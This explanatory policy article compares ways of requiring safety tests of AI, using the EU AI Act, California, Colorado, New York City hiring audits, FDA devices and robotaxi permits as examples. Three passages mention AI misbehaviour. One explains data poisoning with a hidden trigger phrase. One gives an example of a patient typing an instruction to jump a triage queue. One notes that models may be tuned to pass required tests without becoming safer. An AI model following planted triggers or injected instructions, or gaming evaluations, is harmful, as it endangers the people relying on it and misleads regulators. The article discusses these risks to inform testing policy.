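# Safety testing requirements for AI developers: rules for uses compared with rules for models

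## What a safety testing requirement is and where it can attach

A safety testing requirement is a legal duty to examine an artificial intelligence (AI) product for dangers, usually before the public can use it. Regulators have imposed similar duties on drug makers and aircraft builders for decades. AI complicates this because several companies often contribute to one product. A hospital may buy software for reading X-rays from a small firm, which built it on a much larger firm's general-purpose model. Lawmakers can attach the duty to the use, in this case diagnosis, or to the underlying model. That choice determines who pays for the tests and what the testers look for, and may also determine how much testing is done.

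### How an AI product comes together

A developer is a company that trains a model on a very large collection of text, images or other data. Training means repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. The amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the model's training compute, and lawmakers use it as a rough sign of how capable a model is likely to be. Training on broad data produces a general-purpose model, which can draft emails, write software and summarise medical files all on its own. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

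Before people can use a model, it needs an interface and other software, and often extra training for a particular job. OpenAI developed both the model GPT-3.5 and the system built around it, the chatbot ChatGPT. In other cases, a second company, downstream of the developer, turns the model into a hiring tool, and a third organisation, the deployer, uses that tool on applicants. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists seven stages at which a legislature could step in, from chip makers to end users.

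Testing looks different at each step. A developer gives the bare model questions and tasks to find out what it can do, including things it should not do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The company building the hiring tool might give it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. The employer can watch whether recruiters check the tool's scores or just accept them. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) from NIST, the US government's measurement institute, has three similar levels: model testing to confirm what a model can do, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make an application fail) and field testing with people using the application as they normally would. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The pilot shows that one programme can run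 all three levels, but its scenarios were mild (one was a meal planner), so it is weak evidence about catching severe dangers.

A safety test is usually easier to design when the tester knows how the model will be used. *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI* (Brookings, 2024) compares a general-purpose model with a model that helps a bank decide on loans. The lending model takes fixed inputs and predicts only whether the applicant will repay, and researchers have good methods for finding bias in models like that. A hiring department might use a general-purpose model to rate applications or summarise interview notes, while the candidate uses the same model to write a cover letter and a former boss uses it to write a reference. Each use can go wrong differently, so the tester has to guess the uses before guessing the harms.

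### The five parts of a requirement

Any testing requirement has a trigger, the condition that brings a system, model or company under the rule. It also specifies who is responsible for the testing, what the tests are for, who carries them out, and what follows from a bad result. California's *SB 1047*, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, is a useful example because it had all five elements.

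Whether California's Senate Bill 1047 applied depended on the model. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and, after an amendment, cost at least $100 million in computing. The developer had to submit a safety plan explaining how it would test for "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The developer could do the testing itself. From January 2026 it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, though a yearly audit is not an outside test of each model before release. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, and the state's attorney general could seek damages if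 a developer's carelessness led to one.

A rule can be strong in one part and weak in another. A law might require thorough tests of every large model, yet let the developer release a model whatever the results. Or it might give a regulator the power to block a product, but define the covered products so narrowly that the power rarely matters.

### Four kinds of rule

The trigger is the cleanest way to sort the rules that governments have tried or proposed.

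A use-based rule begins to apply when someone puts AI to a listed use, whatever the model. Texas considered such a rule in early 2025, in a bill called HB 1709. It would have applied to AI decisions with a "material impact" on a consumer's access to things like banking, healthcare or employment, and required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticize the approach, point out that such a trigger can apply very broadly. The bill also treated small choices leading up to a decision as decisions, so an employer who posted a job on social media, where an algorithm picks who sees the advertisement, might have needed an impact assessment. A judge might well have rejected that reading of the bill, but an employer who skipped the assessment would have been relying on that.

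A conduct rule is lighter than a use-based rule. It requires no test in advance and punishes the harmful or illegal act afterwards. Ball (2024), in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, illustrates the difference with a European law that bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. When OpenAI demonstrated its GPT-4o model, a researcher pointed his phone at his own face and asked the model to guess his mood. Under a use-based rule, that ordinary feature might be unlawful in a classroom. Under a conduct rule, it would be as lawful as a teacher noticing that a pupil looks sad, and the law would apply only to fraud, discrimination or some other recognised wrong. A conduct rule can still lead to testing, since a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to look for defects first. But the company decides how thoroughly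 to look, and if it does too little, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, the victims bear the losses first and must go to court to recover them.

A model-based rule applies to any model that has a stated property, however people use the model. SB 1047 was one example. So far the property has nearly always been training compute, because developers can estimate it before training starts.

An entity-based rule applies to the company instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour this kind because they think companies change more slowly than models. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into broadly capable AI. They also allow for hybrid rules, in which training one very large model brings the whole company under supervision, including matters such as staff vetting that have little to do with any single model.

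Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has argued, in a passage that Ball quotes, that rules about use or risk often end up with a much broader scope than rules about a specific technology. The Texas bill supports his argument. It left out small businesses that merely used AI, but it would still have reached any larger company that used AI in decisions about hiring, lending or insurance. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations concerns only a handful of companies.

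### How Europe came to regulate both

The European Union (EU) first proposed rules for uses of AI. In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a draft AI Act. The draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), classified systems by their "intended purpose", in line with EU product safety law. An annex listed the high-risk uses. Before selling a system for one of them, a company would have to complete a conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a product meets the legal requirements. For most of the listed uses, the company could do the assessment itself. The Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk.

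This draft required almost nothing of the companies that trained the underlying models, beyond cooperating with their customers. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a history of the negotiations, attributes this gap to the technology of the time. The Commission was thinking of models that each did one task, and it assumed that a firm building a high-risk system could get whatever information it needed from its supplier.

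That assumption did not last. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member governments, agreed to extend some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but providers could avoid them by excluding high-risk uses in their terms. ChatGPT had come out days earlier. By June 2023 the European Parliament had adopted a text that went much further. It would have required developers of foundation models, its term for general-purpose models, to test them, whatever their eventual use, for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and to involve independent experts.

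In November 2023 France and Germany were among the governments opposing a plan for stricter rules on "high-impact" models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Members of the Parliament walked out of a negotiating meeting over the issue, as Euronews reported in *EU AI Act* (2023). In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), France, Germany and Italy argued that the risks lie in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself". They proposed codes of conduct for the models, under which each developer would publish a model card, a short document describing the model's abilities and limits. The card could include the results of bias studies and red teaming. No sanctions would apply at first. In terms of the five parts, the plan had a very wide trigger and initially no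 consequence.

The three governments' premise does not hold for risks that aren't specific to one application. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a security flaw in a base model, which every product built on that model can inherit. A hospital or bank using such a product is poorly placed to find the flaw, let alone repair it. The premise holds for harms like unfair hiring, where much depends on how the employer uses the output.

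The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, and Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. The Act kept its list of high-risk uses and added rules for model developers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must provide documentation. Developers whose models pose "systemic risks" must also evaluate the models and reduce the risks. The law presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Proposals for this threshold had ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 during the negotiations.

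### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 the following year, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His reason, given in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was close to the one the three European governments had given. He wrote that the bill did not take into account "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them. He also warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

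These are two separate complaints, that the trigger covered too much and that it covered too little. The worry about small models has held up well. OpenAI's o1-mini, which appeared that same month, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell outside the bill. The complaint about deployment is weaker, at least against a bill concerned with mass casualties, because someone who wants help with a weapon chooses that use himself, and a list of high-risk settings would not cover it.

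Newsom accepted mandatory precautions in principle. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and he acknowledged that California might have to act alone. He objected mainly to what would trigger the requirements. A year later the state enacted SB 53, which lets the attorney general sue developers who fail to report safety incidents or to follow their own safety frameworks.

### Measuring what a rule produces

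Comparing rules this different requires common measures. The simplest is coverage, the share of systems or models under a rule that went through a safety test before release. The number of systems or models under the rule also matters, because a high share can make a rule that applies to very few look better than it is.

Tests also vary in depth. In the shallowest, a company fills in an assessment form and nobody compares it with what the system does. In the deepest, specialists spend weeks trying to break the system, and field tests follow. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that any set of evaluations can miss new kinds of failure, and that developers may tune a model to pass the required tests without making it safer. Partly for this reason, the tester's independence is a separate criterion. The tester may be the developer's own staff, an auditor paid by the developer, an outside group such as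 the non-profit METR, or a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

A fourth criterion is whether a bad result can stop a release. SB 1047 would have met it on paper, but the European model cards would not have. In practice, a power to block a release also requires an agreed standard for what is safe enough, which is extremely difficult to define. Without one, a company can nearly always call its own result acceptable.

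The amount of new safety research a rule produces is the hardest thing to observe. Research means working out how to measure a danger that nobody could measure before, or how to remove it, whereas running a known test on a new model is only testing. If every company buys the same standard audit, a rule could produce plenty of testing and no research. A rule could even discourage research. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a law's duties begin only once a model shows dangerous properties, a developer would do best not to look for them.

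## How rules for high-risk uses require testing

The high-risk part of the EU's AI Act sets out a use-based rule in full, from the list of uses it covers to monitoring after sale. Its testing duties are already law, but none apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026. As an example, suppose a small company, the supplier, sells hospitals a triage assistant. Patients arriving at an emergency department describe their symptoms to it, and it suggests whom the staff should see first. The assistant runs on a general-purpose model that a much larger developer trained and the supplier pays to use. The supplier has added an interface, a set of instructions and a connection to the hospital's records.

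### Deciding whether the use is on the list

The AI Act places most of the work on the "provider", meaning whoever puts the system on the market under their own name. For the triage assistant, the supplier is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the developer is neither.

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists uses in eight sensitive areas, such as education, employment and policing. One listed use is "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (SpringLex, 2024). Annex I lists EU product laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

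The triage assistant could fall under either annex, depending on what it does. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, puts a tool that ranks emergency patients under Annex III as long as it makes no clinical assessment or diagnosis. A tool that also judged what was wrong with the patient might count as a medical device and follow the procedure for medical devices. This example assumes that the supplier's tool does not make that judgement.

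Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on how the supplier describes it, because the Act classifies systems by the "intended purpose" given in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. In the Commission's examples, software that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords is not on the high-risk list, but software that listens to the same calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency is. The Act also exempts tools with a minor role, such as one that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits and has to read the relevant parts anyway. The Commission's draft guidance on Annex III runs to 148 pages, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. The law firm Osborne Clarke says that, under the draft, one listed module makes the whole system high-risk, so a supplier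 could not avoid the rules by including triage in a large package for scheduling appointments.

The supplier makes this first judgement itself. If it decides that its product is exempt, it must write down its reasons, show them to the national authorities if they ask, and register the product in an EU database. No one else has to approve the decision before the product goes on sale. A product wrongly judged exempt skips all the later tests, so this may well be the weakest step in the procedure.

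### Testing for the stated purpose

The European Commission's *Article 9*, part of its online edition of the Act, sets out the core testing duty. The supplier must first identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Some arise in normal use, for example if the assistant ranks a heart attack below a sprained ankle. Others come from misuse that the supplier could reasonably expect, such as a nurse no longer looking at patients with a low ranking. The supplier must then reduce the risks until those that remain are "acceptable". It need only address risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or the information it provides, so it does not have to address a hospital's shortage of nurses.

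Tests must take place before sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the supplier must choose its pass mark before it sees the results. Suppose it decides that the assistant may miss at most 1% of life-threatening cases. It runs the assistant on the records of 1,000 past patients who turned out to be in danger, and the assistant misses eight. The observed rate of 0.8% is below the threshold, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. To be 95% sure that the true rate was below 1%, the supplier would need about 300 such records with no misses, or a much larger set with only a few. The Act does not settle which of these results meets the threshold, or whether 1% was a sensible threshold.

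An average can also hide failures in particular groups. The supplier must consider whether the assistant is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Small children, for example, describe pain differently from adults. To look for bias, the supplier may need data on ethnicity or disability, which European privacy law protects strictly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the simplification law that also postponed the high-risk duties, sets out when companies may use such data to find and correct bias. They may use it only if invented or anonymous data would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The supplier may also test the assistant in a working hospital before selling it, if it follows a testing plan and other safeguards.

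The European Commission's *Article 15* adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The supplier has to state the assistant's accuracy in the instructions, which lets a hospital compare products, although suppliers may measure accuracy differently. Robustness means that the assistant keeps working when something goes wrong. To test it, the supplier might enter misspelt symptoms, leave out a blood pressure reading or enter two complaints at once, and check that staff have a fallback if the connection to the model fails. To test cybersecurity, the supplier would try to fool the assistant, because a patient could type an instruction to put him at the front of the queue, and a model that follows instructions in ordinary language might act on it.

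### What the supplier cannot see

In all of these tests, the supplier gives the system inputs and examines only its outputs. This is enough to find many failures, but it is a poor way to find problems that began in the model's training.

Article 15 calls, "where appropriate", for measures against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. For example, the attacker might plant documents that make a model misbehave whenever its input contains a certain phrase. To detect this by testing, the supplier would have to guess the phrase. The developer could search the training data, although that is also hard at the scale of a general-purpose model.

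The Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system. If the supplier tests the assistant on published medical cases, the evaluation may not be independent, because the model may have seen those cases and their answers during training. The score would then be too high, and the supplier could not tell by how much. Unpublished hospital records reduce this problem, but a small company may struggle to get them.

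If the developer replaces the model behind its interface, the supplier's test results describe a model the assistant no longer uses, even if the assistant's own software has not changed.

The Act tries to fill these gaps by making the developer share information. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this information should allow product makers "to understand the capabilities and limitations of the model" and to meet their own obligations. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum. The developer must describe the model's intended tasks, permitted uses, architecture, size, accepted formats and licence. It must also describe the type and origin of the data used to develop the model and how it selected that data. The list doesn't include safety test results, so a developer could know that its model gives worse medical answers in Polish than in English and provide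 every required item without disclosing this.

The provider of a high-risk system has a better claim under Article 25, which the 2026 regulation amended. A company that supplies a model for the system must sign a written agreement with the provider, covering the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The regulation also introduced fines for breaching this duty. The duty is potentially much stronger than the annex, because "technical access" could include access for testing. But the two companies write the agreement and have to negotiate what is "necessary" themselves, and a small provider has little bargaining power against one of the largest technology companies in the world.

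A different rule applies if the supplier takes a finished product, say a general chatbot, and turns it into a triage tool. The chatbot's maker must then disclose the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and provide targeted access for testing, which is close to what a tester would want. But the maker can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The supplier would still have the full duty to test, but without the maker's help.

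### Who checks the work

The supplier next compiles technical documentation, which must show how the assistant meets each requirement. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. The conformity assessment follows.

For triage, the supplier does this assessment itself, and no outsider repeats any of the tests. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control" for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) requires the supplier to confirm that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, check its documentation against the rules for high-risk systems, and verify that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation.

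The remaining area is biometrics, which includes identifying people by their faces at a distance. A company may assess its own biometric system only if it has applied official technical standards in full. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Makers of medical devices and other products under Annex I follow the procedure in the law for their product, with the AI requirements added.

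| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Triage assistant that makes no diagnosis, and most other uses in Annex III | The supplier | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system in Annex III | The supplier, if it has fully applied official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a medical device or other product under Annex I | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

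Under self-assessment, the supplier selects the test cases, sets the pass mark and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An honest company with good engineers may do this better than an outsider who has never seen an emergency department, but a careless company can produce the same paperwork. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the assessments.

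Once hospitals start using the assistant, the supplier must follow a monitoring plan, collect evidence of how the product performs and report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. Monitoring could catch problems that laboratory tests miss, such as a slow rise in wrong rankings during a flu epidemic. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as one if the original assessment had not planned for it and the change affected compliance. The supplier therefore needs the developer to promise in the written agreement to announce updates in advance.

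### Why the duties wait for standards

The Act sets few numerical thresholds. It requires accuracy to be "appropriate" and remaining risk to be "acceptable", so engineers cannot tell from the text when they have tested enough. The EU usually addresses this with a harmonised standard, a detailed technical document that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Companies do not have to follow the standard, but if they do, the authorities presume that they have met the corresponding legal requirement. A standard on accuracy might specify how to measure missed emergencies and how large a sample to use.

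Standards would not fix the legal shortcomings that Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found in the provisions themselves, both for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. A standard can also be too lenient. But without one, every supplier sets its own tests, and a national authority that thinks a test too easy has nothing agreed to compare it with. A biometrics company can assess itself only if it has applied the standards. Without them, it would have to use a notified body, and few or none might be ready.

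The standards, the national authorities and the approval of assessment bodies were all late. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. In November 2025 the European Commission, citing these delays, proposed postponing the duties and tying their start to when standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline. The law that the Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026 instead sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. According to its preamble, the postponement was due to the missing standards and authorities, and keeping the old date would have raised costs too much.

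The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission. The duties for the triage assistant start 28 months later, and those for AI in medical devices start three years later. Although the law began as a set of rules for uses, its rules for models took effect first. One likely reason is that they apply to far fewer companies, which could rely on a code of practice while they waited for formal standards. The model developer in this example must already hand over its documentation, but the supplier does not have to test anything under the high-risk rules until December 2027.

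The delay will last longer for products already on sale. If the supplier lawfully sells a single copy of the triage assistant before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling the same version to new hospitals after that date without a conformity assessment. The duties begin only if it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which could matter for state-run hospitals. This exemption is meant to spare companies from certifying old products, but it also gives the supplier a reason to release early and then leave a flawed design alone, because a significant improvement would bring the whole product under the law.

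### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed a use-based law in 2024 that never took effect. The law covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in, "consequential" decisions about consumers. It required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by these systems. It also called for impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. An impact assessment doesn't always involve running the system, but a company would struggle to assess discrimination honestly without looking at the system's results.

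Lawmakers had been trying to revise the law since the governor signed it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the old law was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the change to scrutiny of the old law's breadth by the governor and the federal government.

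The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. Companies must tell consumers about the tools, keep records and respect certain consumer rights. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law removes the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

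Colorado's rules now require very little testing before release. A company that tells applicants about its hiring software and keeps the required records can apparently comply without checking whether the software discriminates. The records may help someone prove discrimination later, and other laws against it still apply, so Colorado has mostly replaced advance checks with punishment after the fact.

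The new law also makes each company pay only for its own share of the fault, whereas the old one would have let a victim recover the full damages from any company responsible. A developer is now liable only for uses that it intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract. If it disclaims hiring as a use, it faces less risk of liability for bad hiring decisions and so has less reason to test for them. The exemption for chatbot makers in Europe has a similar effect.

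### Testing from fear of liability

Some people think the law should require no advance testing. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Matt Perault of the investment firm a16z argues for a conduct rule, saying that governments have long regulated technology by how people use it. No single law governs how companies build computers, but anyone who uses a computer to commit a crime is liable for it. Legislators didn't regulate the basic protocols of the internet and email either, and developers built on them freely. Perault writes that in most cases the laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair trading already apply whether or not the offender used AI. He would rather spend money on enforcing those laws, for example by training prosecutors, than on compliance rules that he thinks favour large companies over startups.

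Perault's post is about punishing harm and does not explain what would lead companies to test. Under his rule, they would test only out of fear of paying for harm they could have prevented.

The threat of a lawsuit can lead to testing of the triage assistant. If the assistant ranks a dying patient last, the family knows who died and where, and hospital records show what it recommended. The hospital is easy to find and has money or insurance to pay damages, so it has good reason to demand test results before it buys. It may also require the supplier to cover any losses from a faulty product, which gives the supplier a reason to seek test results from the developer. An insurer might demand tests too, and a hospital might even ask for better evidence than a self-assessed conformity procedure would produce.

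The threat of a lawsuit is much weaker when victims cannot tell that anything went wrong. A rejected job applicant rarely learns that software scored her low because of her age, and she cannot easily compare her score with other people's. Small losses spread over thousands of people may lead to no lawsuit. Victims also cannot collect more in damages than a company can pay. A supplier with few assets and no insurance faces the same bankruptcy whether its product kills one patient or fifty, so beyond a certain point the size of the danger stops affecting how much it tests.

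Perault's rule is weakest when the person who does the harm is not the company that could have tested the model. He compares AI to a hammer: if someone attacks a person with one, the law punishes the attacker and does not regulate how hammers are made. That is reasonable for hammers because everyone knows what they can do, but the developer of a general-purpose model often does not know what it can do until after testing it. Suppose a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The developer is the one who could discover this before release, but Perault would apply the law to the amateur, who may be dead, untraceable or indifferent to punishment, and who certainly could not pay for the damage an epidemic causes.

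Courts could narrow this gap by holding developers responsible for misuse they should have foreseen. A developer that expected such rulings would have a reason to test for dangerous abilities, but also to be careful about what it wrote down, because a record of a danger it found and did not fix would be useful evidence for anyone who sued.

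## Testing done under use-based rules in hiring, medicine and driving

Europe's duties for high-risk AI have not taken effect, so evidence on how much testing use-based rules produce has to come from older rules. New York City's law on hiring software, the US federal process for medical devices and California's permits for driverless cars all have usable records, and they have led to very different amounts of testing.

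### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and gender bias within the past year. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The audit mostly consists of calculating the share of each group that the tool selects and dividing it by the highest share for any group. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.84. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool (other discrimination laws would still apply). The audit does not have to cover age or disability, or whether the tool picks people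 who turn out to be good at the job. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, less than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

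The other 95% may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's narrow reading, the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule a human conclusion. If recruiters see a score but give it no more weight than the interview, the employer can decide that the law does not apply, and it does not have to tell anyone. An employer that posts nothing may therefore have no such software, may have concluded in good faith that its software is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had covered tools. If only 36 did, half of them published an audit, but if 300 did, 6% published one.

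Jacob Metcalf, one of the study's co-authors, said that employers have "almost unlimited discretion" over whether they fall under the law, according to the accountants' society NYSSCPA (2024). That discretion may also have skewed the published results. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer with a bad result also had good reason to decide that its tool was exempt, since a rejected applicant could use a published ratio of 0.6 in a lawsuit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains why a lawyer might advise an employer not to post an audit.

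New York City can charge $500 to $1,500 for each violation after the first, and every day of use counts separately, so using an unaudited tool for a year could cost more than $500,000. But the city can only fine violations it detects. The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. He found it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received two complaints, and only three of 12 test calls reached the right office. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the state's auditors found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

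The shortage of complaints is not surprising, since applicants cannot complain about software they don't know about. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement will probably improve. But better complaint handling would not change the definition that lets employers exempt themselves.

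### Medical devices

In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling any device except some low-risk kinds. The maker runs the tests and the FDA reviews the results. This rule is much harder to ignore than New York's, because a hospital can check whether a product is authorised before buying it.

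An FDA bulletin lists three routes to market. Most AI devices use 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device that have low or moderate risk and no suitable existing device for comparison. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and generally requires clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

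The maker of a program that detects bleeding in brain scans might collect several hundred stored scans, ask specialists to agree on which ones show a bleed, and count how many of those the program catches and how many false alarms it raises. For 510(k) clearance, the maker would compare these results with those of an earlier program with the same purpose. The comparison is quick and inexpensive, but it provides little evidence of whether patients do better when a hospital installs the program. And if the FDA cleared the earlier program by comparing it with a still older one, the case for all three may depend on a single modest study.

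The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The true number is probably higher, because the FDA does not claim that the list is complete. Every product on the list went through some review before sale, so medicine does very well on coverage.

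IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) puts radiology's share of the entries at 76%, and the study behind AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found growth concentrated in specialties that rely heavily on images. Testing is easiest in those fields because hospitals already have thousands of old scans and often know what was wrong with the patients. Even so, published evidence of testing is patchy. According to IntuitionLabs, nearly half of the FDA's public summaries for a group of 691 devices authorised by late 2023 did not describe the design of any study. Reviewers see more than the agency publishes, so a missing description doesn't prove that there was no study, but hospitals can't use unpublished studies to choose between products.

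As of September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist. Language models are still common in medicine, because many of their uses fall outside the definition of a device. A 2016 federal law exempts administrative software and some software that advises doctors who can check its reasoning independently. A general chatbot that its developer does not offer for diagnosis can answer questions about chest pain without FDA review. Whether review is required depends on the maker's intended use, much as it does in Europe, and the maker of a general-purpose product can truthfully say that it had no particular medical use in mind.

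A company seeking authorisation for a diagnostic chatbot would struggle to design a test covering every question a patient might ask, and would have no obvious earlier device to compare the chatbot with. MedTech Dive, which tracks the FDA's list, describes generative AI and general-purpose models as a challenge for regulators.

### Driverless cars in California

Companies need a permit to test or run self-driving cars on California's public roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing with nobody at the wheel, and for deployment, meaning commercial use. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

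Few companies get through all the stages. Thirty-six held a permit to test with a driver in June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Six had at some point received a permit for driverless testing, and three had received a permit for driverless deployment. Some companies presumably never wanted to go further in California, so these figures don't give a failure rate.

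Rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 require an ordinary car to complete at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before commercial use (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Heavy trucks must complete ten times as many at each stage. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles are safe enough. The safety case must address at least 14 areas, and the DMV will judge its substance, with help from outside experts if necessary, according to the law firm Covington (2026). To grant a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules do not define this phrase, which is about as vague as "acceptable" risk in Europe's AI Act. The DMV decides what the phrase means in California,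 whereas under the European law the company decides in most cases.

Meeting the mileage minimum is weak evidence of safety by itself. According to a benchmark published by the robotaxi company Waymo, human drivers in the cities where it operates are involved in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car as safe as an average human driver would have roughly a 69% chance of covering 100,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car with twice the injury crash rate would have a 47% chance. Serious-injury crashes are much rarer, at about 0.2 per million miles, so a company would need around 14 million miles without one to be 95% confident that its cars did better than people.

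The industry was already driving far more test miles than the minimum before that minimum existed. The table's figures for the first year come from the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024), and those for the second come from the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The last row combines the DMV's total for 2025 with the driverless figure from the California State Assembly.

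| Year ending 30 November | Test miles with a safety driver | Driverless test miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5,801,069 | 3,267,792 |
| 2024 | 3,945,171 | 552,895 |
| 2025 | more than 4.8 million | 4.192 million |

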